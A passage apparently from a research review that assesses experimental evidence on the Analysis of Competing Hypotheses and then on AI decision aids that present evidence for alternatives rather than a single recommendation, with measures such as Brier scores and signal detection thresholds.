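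Anyone designing a review form could easily use this result, but it comes from one problem with two hypotheses, and nobody in the experiment had to rate evidence or learn Heuer's counting rule. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one feature of ACH, not the whole method. They also could not distinguish people who weighed evidence for and against a hypothesis from people who looked only at contradictions. People who look only at contradictions can also go wrong, by rejecting a hypothesis that has a few points against it but much in its favour.

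The same team gave this problem, in Heuer's layout, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course. Only 19% of them counted only the supporting evidence, compared with 62% of the British participants who saw the same layout. The groups differed in age, country and training, so the cause of this difference is unclear, but it is much larger than the difference between layouts. The researchers used a further problem to distinguish the remaining strategies, and found that 66% of the Dutch participants weighed both supporting and contradicting evidence, while 15% relied only on contradictions, as Heuer recommends. This last group was the least responsive to the credibility of the evidence. Three of its nine members changed their answer when they should have, compared with 98% of those who weighed both kinds of evidence.

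Dhami and colleagues conclude that most analysts do not suffer from confirmation bias. That goes further than their evidence, because nobody in the Dutch study started with a favourite hypothesis. The participants first saw hypotheses A and B in the study materials, with the evidence already marked. Counting only the supporting evidence is a different mistake from overrating evidence for something one already believes. The former analysts in the battleship experiment made the second mistake, though less than the other participants did.

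A larger experiment, by Maegherman and colleagues, did give participants an initial suspect. According to Dhami and colleagues, 191 law students read a scenario in which someone appeared guilty and then chose what further questions to ask. Some had training in ACH, and the others received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and both lowered their estimates of his guilt by similar amounts, so there was again little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

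### Expert witnesses who know which side hired them

In the most recent experiment, participants had a reason to favour one answer before they read the case file. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) studied adversarial allegiance, the tendency of expert witnesses to favour the side that hired them. They recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how experts assess the credibility of a witness. Each participant received a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. The lawyers' messages argued for their own side, while the court's presented both sides. All participants then read the same file on an alleged case of child sexual abuse, which the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous.

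About half of the participants assessed the case in the usual German way. The others entered between 3 and 20 pieces of information in an ACH matrix with three hypotheses: the abuse happened, the accusation was a deliberate lie, or other people's suggestions had shaped the statement. They then pruned the matrix and compared the hypotheses by Heuer's rule.

All participants then rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100 and named the evidence they had found most compelling. Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's choice of evidence from −1 (all of it favoured the defence) to +1 (all of it favoured the alleged victim).

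| Retained by | Credibility, usual method | Credibility, ACH | Evidence score, usual method | Evidence score, ACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyer | 27.6 | 26.8 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | 24.2 | 31.6 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defence | 21.5 | 19.0 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The two sides did not differ significantly in their credibility ratings, but they did in their choice of evidence, with people retained by the defence picking evidence more favourable to it. ACH had no significant effect on either measure. The gap in evidence scores between the sides was wider with ACH (0.23) than without it (0.14), though chance could account for the difference. Of the 31 people who used ACH for the defence, 26 named only evidence that favoured the defence.

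The two methods produced lists that are hard to compare, so that last figure is weaker evidence against ACH than it looks. The ACH group chose about four items each from a matrix they had already pruned, while the control group wrote down between five and six. A shorter list is more likely to be one-sided. The people who coded the evidence could also consult the ACH group's matrices to decide which side an item favoured, but they had only the wording of the control group's items. The credibility ratings do not have these problems, and ACH did not significantly change them either.

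Otzipka and Volbert planned for 206 participants but could not find enough people with the necessary knowledge. With 159, they still had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed a small benefit from ACH.

### Were the tests fair to ACH?

A defender of ACH could object that these experiments took hours at most, whereas analysts spend days or weeks on a difficult problem. Participants in the battleship study completed the tutorial and analysis in two hours or less, the British trainees had half a day's teaching, and the German participants finished in 32 minutes on average. A newly learned procedure takes attention away from the evidence, and practice might reduce that distraction.

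Dhami and colleagues replied in 2019 that their tribe problem should have suited ACH unusually well, because it included all the hypotheses and evidence, involved no deception, and used exact numbers. They see no reason why a method that doesn't help there should help when the evidence is incomplete, unreliable or deliberately misleading.

This reply is fair about unreliable evidence but less convincing about memory. A matrix is partly meant to keep track of more evidence than an analyst can hold in mind, and someone with 12 facts on one page hardly needs that help. The battleship experiment, the one that found some benefit, used 60 items. Cheikes and colleagues call for experiments with hundreds or thousands of items, since real problems can involve that many.

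The experiments also gave participants the hypotheses, or made them obvious, so the results could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. Generating hypotheses is the first step in Heuer's method, and it may matter most when a model has given only one answer.

In three of the experiments, the researchers compared ACH with a shorter instruction to do some of the same things. Dhami and colleagues asked the untrained British analysts to consider how likely every hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Maegherman's control group learned about cognitive bias. Otzipka and Volbert reminded their control group that German courts have required expert witnesses since 1999 to consider and reject alternative hypotheses before they call an allegation credible. The results suggest that a full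 matrix adds little to such an instruction, but they don't show how ACH compares with no instruction at all. The control group in the battleship study had no such instruction, although Dhami and colleagues point out that some of its members already knew ACH and may have used it.

Otzipka and Volbert describe two experiments by Sauerland and colleagues with mock expert witnesses. Telling the witnesses to consider information on both sides did not reduce their allegiance, and neither did giving them three alternative scenarios. This is some evidence against defending ACH on the grounds that the short instruction worked so well that ACH had nothing left to improve.

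An agency that adopts ACH will get the method as its staff apply it, although defenders might also say that analysts who ignore Heuer's counting rule are not really using ACH. Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also found that UK Defence Intelligence departs from Heuer in its handbook by telling analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. Two agencies can therefore both report using ACH while following quite different procedures.

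*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter in a book by the researcher who ran the British experiment on Iraqi weapons, draws on a meta-analysis and finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects intelligence analysis differently from other judgments. The same analysis suggests that the effect of order probably depends on the amount of information, how much people must recall and whether they have to answer for their conclusions. Those conditions differ between a laboratory and an office, so laboratory results may not fully apply to working analysts.

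Defenders of ACH have not produced an experiment that shows a benefit under better conditions. Several intelligence communities promote ACH, yet Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, observe that it has received little empirical testing. Some of the other cited studies could not have shown whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues describe one in which nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH, so there was no comparison group. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was strongest where the members had started with similar beliefs. Another set of experiments, with 27 junior engineers, compared ACH with techniques that mainly serve other purposes, and ACH did not consistently perform better.

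Given current evidence, ACH seems unlikely to reliably reduce confirmation bias by a large amount, at least with the amount of training that analysts usually get in these studies. It could still have a small benefit, or a larger one for inexperienced people with a lot of evidence to sort.

### What carries over to a model's prediction

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use ACH or not while they could see an algorithm's prediction. Any claim that ACH protects reviewers from a model's influence, or fails to, is an extrapolation from experiments that didn't include a model.

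The German study is the closest parallel to reviewing an AI prediction. Its participants read someone else's preferred conclusion before they opened the file, much as a fraud analyst sees a risk score at the top of a case file. Filling in a matrix afterwards did not reliably make their use of the evidence more balanced, so organisations have no experimental basis for treating a completed matrix as a safeguard. The mismatches among the British trainees are another reason for caution, because a reviewer could fill in every cell and still write down the model's answer.

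The battleship experiment suggests that a model's influence might be hard to notice when it affects how reviewers weigh evidence. A reviewer who has seen a high fraud score may read every document correctly but give slightly too much weight to the suspicious ones, so a supervisor who looked for misread documents would find nothing wrong. Nobody has shown that a model's score has this effect, but an experimenter could test for it by comparing the ratings of reviewers who saw the score with the ratings of those who did not.

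ACH might still help people who work with models, even though it mostly failed without them. Participants in these experiments generally read the evidence, because that was the task. A busy reviewer with a model may approve its answer without opening the file, and a form that requires a rating for each document could make her look at the evidence. That would reduce automation bias even if it did nothing about confirmation bias.

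The experiments also don't show whether weaker influence would improve people's judgments. The explosion on the Iowa and the German abuse case had no known answer, so the researchers could measure how evenly people treated the evidence but not whether they were right. The defence's letter also gave an expert witness no good reason to change her conclusion, whereas a risk score from an accurate model would.

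A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to use ACH or their usual method. It should include some files with no prediction, as well as the mix of correct and wrong predictions that any fair test needs. ACH may change people's judgments even when they see no prediction, and without such files an experimenter could mistake that change for resistance to the model's predictions. Agencies that already teach ACH could run this test cheaply by copying the 2019 design, in which half of the analysts took the course before the experiment and half afterwards.

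## Experiments on whether ACH makes probability judgments more accurate

Even if ACH does little about confirmation bias, it might still lead people to better answers. Testing this requires a problem with a known answer, such as the tribe problem that 50 British trainee analysts worked on. The 2019 paper by Dhami and colleagues examined the analysts' notes. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) had already scored the probabilities the analysts gave at the end.

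### The tribe problem and its correct answer

The analysts had to work out a captured man's tribe from 12 features, and they knew how common each feature was in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda and Dengo were under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The man had six of the features and lacked the other six, and the analysts were told that all of this information was accurate.

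Bayes' rule gives an exact answer from these figures if the features are independent of one another within each tribe, as Mandel and colleagues assumed.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the features alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The man's features alone suggest he is an Acanda, but that tribe is so small that he is most likely a Conda. An analyst who used the features perfectly but forgot the tribes' shares of the population (the base rates) would pick the Acanda, the least likely of the four tribes.

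The half with ACH training had to follow all eight steps, and the rest could work however they liked. Everyone then gave the probability that the man came from each tribe, and separate probabilities that he came from a friendly tribe (Bango or Dengo) and from a hostile one (Acanda or Conda).

Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance between an analyst's four estimates and the correct probabilities. They also checked whether the estimates were coherent, meaning that they obeyed the rules of probability. The man belongs to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should sum to 100%. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so at least one of her estimates must be too high. Her estimates are 12, 15, 6 and 1 percentage points away from the correct probabilities, so her average error is 8.5 points.

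### What happened to the estimates

| | ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average total for the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Average total for friendly and hostile | 95% | 98% |
| Average error | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between ratings of each feature's usefulness and its actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Both groups gave probabilities that added up to close to 100% for two possibilities but far more than 100% for four. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, in which people give the parts of a possibility more total probability than they give the whole.

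The ACH group's totals were further above 100%, and its estimates were less accurate. Karvetski and Mandel later summarised the result as less coherent and marginally less accurate judgment. But if ACH had no effect, chance would produce differences this large about one time in seven. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. Any benefit on this problem was therefore probably small, but the result doesn't establish that ACH did harm.

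ACH did help analysts recognise which features were useful. Someone who knows only the population shares does best by guessing Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Learning whether the man is under 40 raises that to 58.5%, while learning whether he has a job raises it only to 45.5%. The ACH group's ratings followed these differences much more closely than the other group's, and the gap between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

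But this knowledge did not improve the ACH group's probabilities. Among analysts without ACH, those who rated the features well also tended to give more accurate probabilities (a correlation of 0.42), while with ACH the correlation was only 0.10. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH trains people to compare hypotheses on one item of evidence at a time, then gives them a crude rule for combining the items. They had not expected this result and ask for a replication, which seems wise because two groups of 25 could easily differ this much by chance.

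In the later analysis by Dhami and colleagues, 23 of the 25 analysts trained in ACH listed all 12 features among the information they had used, compared with 17 of the 25 without the training. The trained analysts therefore considered more of the evidence about the man, but they mostly left out the population shares, which would have ruled out the Acanda.

### Correcting the estimates afterwards

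Mandel and colleagues also tried two statistical corrections, which leave the analysts' reasoning alone and change only the numbers they produced.

In this study, recalibration replaces an analyst's probabilities with the closest set that sums to 100%. For the analyst who gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, it subtracts 5 points from each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Her estimates are now coherent but no more accurate. The first two moved towards the correct values and the other two moved away, so her average error is still 8.5 points.

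The correction helps more when the total is further from 100%, as it was for most of these analysts. Someone who gave 30%, 40%, 50% and 40%, a total of 160%, would have an average error of 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from each estimate produces the same corrected set and reduces the average error to 8.5 points.

Across all 50 analysts, recalibration reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Simply dividing each estimate by the analyst's total reduced it slightly more, to 13. Recalibration also reduced the gap between the two groups to about one point, so the ACH group's lower accuracy came almost entirely from its inflated totals.

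The second correction was to average the recalibrated estimates of several analysts. The correct probability for Conda is 46%. If one analyst says 60% and another says 30%, they are wrong by 14 and 16 points, but their average of 45% is wrong by only one point because one estimate is too high and the other too low. If they had said 20% and 30%, their average would be wrong by 21 points, the same as the average of their individual errors.

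Averaging all 50 recalibrated sets reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than the original 23. Very small groups achieved most of the gain. Adding a second analyst and then a third produced a statistically significant improvement, but no further addition did. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts didn't help either.

These gains look less impressive beside what someone could score without examining the man's features at all:

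| Source of the four estimates | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 points |
| Analysts' original estimates | 23 points |
| Analysts' estimates after recalibration | 15 points |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 points |
| Population shares copied from the page | 9.5 points |
| All 50 analysts, recalibrated and averaged | 9 points |

Assigning 25% to each of the four tribes would have been more accurate than the typical analyst's estimates, even after recalibration. Averaging the analysts' estimates reduced the error, but Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random estimates reduced it by a similar amount, because averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle. Averaging the analysts' estimates also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random estimates did not, so the analysts' estimates contained some information.

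The evidence for averaging outside the laboratory is also open to dispute. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that American intelligence analysts forecast more accurately in a classified prediction market, which pools many people's forecasts, than in conventional analysis. Mandel (2019), who favours such methods, advised some scepticism about whether the market had done better and whether pooling was the reason. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all 50 analysts had first seen the same wrong prediction from a model and moved towards it, their average would have moved towards it too.

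### When the evidence is uncertain

Real analysts rarely know that exactly 90% of a tribe is under 40, so Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with more realistic evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six graffiti cases, in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included claims from two informants and a background check that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely". A code used in NATO intelligence work showed each informant's reliability, from A to F, and each claim's credibility, from 1 to 6.

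Participants randomly assigned to use ACH rated the quality and relevance of each item of evidence, filled in a matrix, and added up inconsistency scores the way a common ACH program does. The others estimated the probabilities without these steps.

The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment tested coherence rather than accuracy. Before seeing the cases, participants said what probability each term conveyed to them. On average, they took "likely" to mean 68% and gave a claim with the best rating, A1, an 83% chance of being right. Karvetski and Mandel could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant should have concluded from their own figures.

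Suppose "likely" means 75% to one participant, an A1 claim has a 95% chance of being right, and a claim rated F3 (reliability unknown, possibly true) has a 55% chance. The background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist, and an F3 informant agrees, but an A1 informant says he is a gang member. The odds that he is a street artist are

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.19, which is a probability of about 16%.

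By her own figures, the participant should give "gang member" 84%. People changed their minds far too little. Their own figures implied probabilities that were 33 points away from 50% on average, but their answers, after Karvetski and Mandel scaled them to sum to 100%, were only 13 points away. ACH had no significant effect on how closely people's answers matched their own figures, how far their unscaled answers exceeded 100% in total (13 to 21 points, depending on the cases), or how often their final choice matched the hypothesis they had called more probable (74% overall).

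Participants who used ACH were, if anything, less consistent. The six cases formed three pairs with the same evidence but the two answers swapped, so a consistent person would swap her probabilities too. The average inconsistency between paired cases was 22 points in the ACH group and 18 in the other group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that the additional ratings may add noise or take attention away from the case.

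ACH users also gave weight to evidence they had judged worthless. If a participant thinks an informant has a 50% chance of being right, the informant's claim should count equally for both hypotheses. But such claims moved the ratings towards what the informant had said, about a third as much as evidence the participant considered certain. Three such claims could therefore cancel out one that the participant considered certain. The other group never filled in a matrix, so the experiment doesn't show whether ACH caused this mistake.

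These participants weren't analysts, and each case had only three items of evidence, so a matrix was hardly necessary. The study is stronger evidence that ACH doesn't fix how people generally handle uncertain evidence than that it fails trained professionals.

A third experiment, reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), compared ACH with a procedure that takes people through Bayes' rule step by step. Neither method improved accuracy, and ACH made people's probabilities less coherent. Recalibration and averaging again produced large gains. According to Karvetski and Mandel, averaged judgments in that experiment were more accurate before people used ACH than after.

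Neither method helped people handle overlapping evidence. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Pointing out an overlap may therefore not be enough to stop a reviewer from counting a report twice, once directly and once through a model's prediction.

### Whether the tribe problem was a fair test

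The researchers argued that exact statistics and a complete list of hypotheses should have made the problem easier for ACH, but the numbers they chose made it hard for Heuer's counting rule. Suppose an analyst rates a feature as inconsistent with a tribe when fewer than half its members would match the man on it. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then have five inconsistencies each. In each tribe, only 10% of members would match him on two of these features, and 25% would on each of the other three. The Dengo have the same five and two weaker ones.

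An analyst who followed the rule exactly would therefore have a three-way tie, however much extra weight she gave to strong inconsistencies. The Dengo, the second most likely tribe, would come last, or tie with the others if she ignored weak inconsistencies. In the ACH group, 20 of 25 analysts had at least one tie in their final ranking, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four tribes.

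This makes it hard to blame the result on analysts who didn't follow the method. Few of the trained analysts used Heuer's rule, but on this problem, wider use would probably have produced more ties rather than more correct answers. A better defence of ACH is that analysts could have added the population shares as a thirteenth row. If they had rated the small shares of the Acanda and Bango as inconsistent and the other two shares as neutral, the Conda would have come first. ACH allows such a row, but these analysts' training evidently didn't prompt many of them to add one.

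Neglect of base rates doesn't explain the ACH group's larger errors either. Someone who used the 12 features perfectly but ignored the base rates would be off by about 14.5 points on average, compared with 26 points for the ACH group. After recalibration, the two groups were almost equally accurate, although far more of the untrained analysts had used the base rates.

The matrix could be the cause, because it doesn't require the probabilities of the hypotheses to sum to 100%. An analyst can find little evidence against three tribes and then call all three probable. But most of the untrained analysts drew a matrix too, so the experiment didn't isolate its effect. Researchers could isolate it by giving one group the matrix alone, another a matrix with a row for base rates, and a third a form that accepts only probabilities that sum to 100%.

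The ratings are another possible source of error. ACH doesn't define the difference between "inconsistent" (−1) and "highly inconsistent" (−2), so analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. An analyst who rates those three items −2 gives B a total of −6 and favors A, which has −5. An analyst who reserves −2 for even stronger evidence rates them −1, which gives B a total of −3, and favors B.

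The sample was also small. With 25 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference in accuracy as large as the one it found. All 50 analysts came from one organisation, had little experience, and judged the same captured man. Testing more analysts would not have solved the problem of using a single case, because a different man's features might have led ACH's count to the right tribe.

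Coulthart concluded in a 2017 review that ACH is effective and that the evidence for it is highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because earlier studies were small, often lacked a suitable comparison group, and almost never measured accuracy.

### ACH as a record of reasoning

Defenders of ACH can reply that the method ranks hypotheses and isn't meant to produce the probabilities these experiments tested. Heuer also recommends it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* as a way to leave an "audit trail". On this view, the matrix is worth having if a colleague can use it to find the weak point in an argument, even if the analyst's own estimate is no more accurate.

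This reply's claim about ranking is weak, because the ACH group ranked the tribes no better than the others did. Its claim about records has some support. Some trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices. That is a problem if the matrix is meant to explain the conclusion, but a supervisor could at least have noticed the mismatch and asked about it.

None of the experiments in this section gave the finished matrices to a second reader, so they don't show whether the matrices help anyone catch mistakes. The trained analysts' inconsistent scoring would also make the matrices harder for a supervisor to check. An organisation could still keep the matrix as a record and ask separately for probabilities that sum to 100%, preferably from two or three people who have not seen each other's answers.

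## AI that presents alternatives instead of one recommendation

ACH relies on a person to think of alternatives that a model's answer may have led them to overlook. The model could instead present the alternatives and withhold its own answer. Tim Miller proposed such a system in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). The user picks a hypothesis to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against it, usually without a verdict. Miller calls this evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven support.

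Miller explains the idea with two imaginary friends, both with good judgment. Bluster always announces an answer, even when unsure of it, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning, gives you evidence for and against it, does the same for any other plan you mention, and never offers an answer. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, which is weak evidence that Prudence would lead them to better decisions.

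Miller argues that most AI decision aids resemble Bluster, including those that explain their recommendations. An explanation usually gives reasons for the recommended answer and against the others. A user who suspects a different answer gets no evidence in its favour, so she may settle on the recommendation too early.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which has seven possible diagnoses. His version highlights the three plausible ones and lets the doctor open each one. Under basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, she would see that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. She adds what she knows about the patient and decides for herself.

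This display resembles a column of Heuer's matrix, but the AI has filled in the cells and selected which columns to highlight, so the doctor may never examine the four diagnoses it filtered out.

Another difference is that Heuer wants all plausible hypotheses listed first, while Miller lets the user start from a hunch, because research suggests that experts work this way. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who stuck to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

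Miller thinks his design suits infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He expects it to take more effort than a recommendation, and concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Early tests of the proposal

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Their model calculated how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age, supported each price class:

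weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature in this class / probability of the feature in the other classes)

The weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a positive weight supports the class and a negative one counts against it. If a feature is four times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, its weight for "high" is log 4, or 1.39. A feature half as common has a weight of −0.69. If the features are independent within each class, the two weights add up to 0.69, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.

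One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for all three classes but no prediction. A third saw the evidence behind the prediction without being told which class it referred to. The researchers chose the houses so that the model predicted the wrong class for half of them.

| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for an unnamed class | Evidence for every class |
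|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Participants who saw evidence for every class scored significantly better than either other group, and all three groups took about 18 minutes. But nobody did well compared with the 0.25 that a participant would have scored by giving every chosen class a 50% chance.

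Showing people evidence for every class instead of a prediction reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points and raised underreliance by about 7. The benefit outweighed the harm with a model that was wrong half the time. If the same rates held for a more accurate model, the net benefit would disappear once the model was right about 76% of the time. Over 100 houses, people would then lose about five correct answers and gain at most five. However, people might rely more on a model they knew to be more accurate.

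Withholding the prediction also did not fully hide it. The classes were equally common, so the model predicted the class with the highest total weight, and participants could work out the prediction by adding up the evidence. Le and colleagues describe one house where all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone chose medium, but the price was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, but it was the model's mistake, shown as evidence instead of as a prediction. The display was more useful when the evidence was mixed, because people could see that two classes were about equally well supported.

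*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a more discouraging result. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. One group could press buttons to see a model's evidence for and against this. Other groups saw the evidence immediately, a recommendation, both, or no AI output.

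| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence shown immediately | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The group with the buttons had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. That group also took longer than the groups with no AI or a recommendation alone, and this difference was statistically significant. Only 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened evidence in every round, which is the lack of engagement Miller had worried about.

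When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the 20 facts on average, and those with the buttons mentioned fewer than two. He suggests that people left some of the thinking to the AI even though it gave no recommendation. Those with the buttons may also have mentioned fewer facts because they spent part of their answer describing the AI.

Kornowicz's experiment collected four estimates per person, which gives a noisy measure of accuracy, and its model could help little, since 44% of the people without AI were more accurate than the model. Kornowicz also made people ask for the evidence, while Le and colleagues showed it by default. His experiment still raises a doubt about theirs, which had no group without AI and so could not show that any display improved on unaided judgment.

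### How to measure a decision threshold

Accuracy alone can't show whether a display has changed how people decide. Two fraud analysts may distinguish fraud from honest invoices equally well, yet one accuses a supplier on much weaker evidence than the other. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates these two things. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of true cases where the person says yes, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of false cases where the person says yes:

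d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2.05. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the person tells true cases from false ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. A c of 0 means the person favours neither answer, and a positive c means they are reluctant to say yes.

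Suppose an analyst catches 50% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest suppliers. Her d' is 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05, and her c is −0.5 × (0 − 2.05), or about 1.03. After the company installs a model, she catches 60% of frauds and wrongly flags 3.6% of honest suppliers. Z(60%) is 0.25 and Z(3.6%) is −1.80, so her d' is still about 2.05 but her c has fallen to about 0.77. She has become more willing to flag suppliers without getting better at recognising fraud.

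The change can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio. If the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in true and false cases, a person says yes when the evidence is at least e^(c × d') times as probable in a true case as in a false one. The ratio the analyst requires has fallen from about 8 to about 5.

### Recommendations lowered the threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare recommendations with Miller's design. They showed 290 members of the British public sets of 16 words and asked them to judge whether a given theme was present. The words came from puzzles with deliberately misleading clues. Each person did ten training trials with feedback, then ten without. The researchers generated the AI's outputs in advance with GPT-4 and calibrated them to be right 70% of the time.

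Participants were randomly assigned to one of five conditions, four of them with some form of AI help. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold changed as follows:

| AI help | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (p = .137) |

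Every condition with a recommendation significantly lowered the threshold. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between conditions, so an experiment that reported only accuracy would have missed the change.

Participants who saw a recommendation still shifted when they also had tools for exploring alternatives. This matters for designers because adding a panel of alternatives below an existing recommendation is much easier than removing the recommendation. The shift was largest when participants saw the explanation, although one might expect an explanation to make people more careful.

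People who explored without a recommendation took longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The difference adds up to more than half an hour over 100 cases.

Benk and Miller conclude that exploration without a recommendation preserves people's own threshold. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that recommendations lower it. The estimated shift of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.03. That range includes both no change and a shift as large as the one that recommendations produced.

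They also don't report a direct test of exploration against a plain recommendation. Those two estimates differ by 0.10. If the groups were about equally large and variable, that difference would also have a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could explain it. The difference between exploration and a recommendation with an explanation is 0.25, which is much harder to explain by chance.

They also claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices. But the "experts" were participants who knew more about the task, and none took part as professionals. Participants' knowledge predicted their sensitivity but not their threshold, which shows that people with more and less knowledge had similar thresholds overall. To show that recommendations affected both groups equally, the researchers would have to compare the size of the shift in each. A forensic examiner with years of training and a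 professional standard for declaring a match might respond quite differently.

### Whether a lower threshold is worse

The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" can reduce errors, because people without AI already had a strict threshold, with a c of about 1.16 in the statistical model. In the fraud example, the stricter analyst misses 50 of 100 frauds and wrongly flags two of 100 honest suppliers, for a total of 52 errors. With the lower threshold she makes about 44, and at a c of 0 with the same sensitivity she would make about 30. A recommendation that made her less strict would therefore improve her accuracy, even if she learned nothing from it about which suppliers were guilty.

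Benk and Miller found no such improvement, but a shift of 0.2 in the threshold would probably change accuracy by only a few percentage points. Their experiment could easily have missed a change that small, since it had about 58 people per condition and ten test trials each.

The timing of the shift can also be interpreted in more than one way. Participants who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds between training and testing, while those without a recommendation did not. Benk and Miller compare the recommendation to a moving anchor. But the training included feedback, and participants who learned from it that they kept missing themes would have been right to lower their thresholds.

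The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If frauds and honest cases are equally common, a likelihood ratio of 8 is the right threshold when a false accusation is eight times as harmful as a missed fraud. If honest suppliers are far more common, the threshold should be higher. The lower threshold in the example would raise the number of wrongly accused suppliers from 20 to 36 per 1,000 honest ones, which a company might find unacceptable even if its total errors fell.

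An organisation therefore has to decide what threshold it wants before it can judge whether a display has done harm. How the threshold moved also matters. An analyst who lowered hers after thinking about the cost of missed fraud would have a reason for the change, whereas participants in this experiment may not have noticed any change.

Participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell true themes from false ones, did not improve significantly. This is disappointing because a recommendation that is right 70% of the time contains useful information, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the reviewer. Participants who used it well should have improved.

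### Doctors and multiple treatment options

Miller recommends presenting the evidence for and against each alternative, but medical software often just lists treatments. Designers have had some reason to keep such lists short. In a well-known experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, 47% of doctors departed from an existing plan when offered one alternative, but only 28% did so when offered two.

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a trial without AI. The trial gave 402 American doctors two cases, one of which closely followed the earlier experiment. Doctors chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one alternative, and in 62% when they saw two or more.

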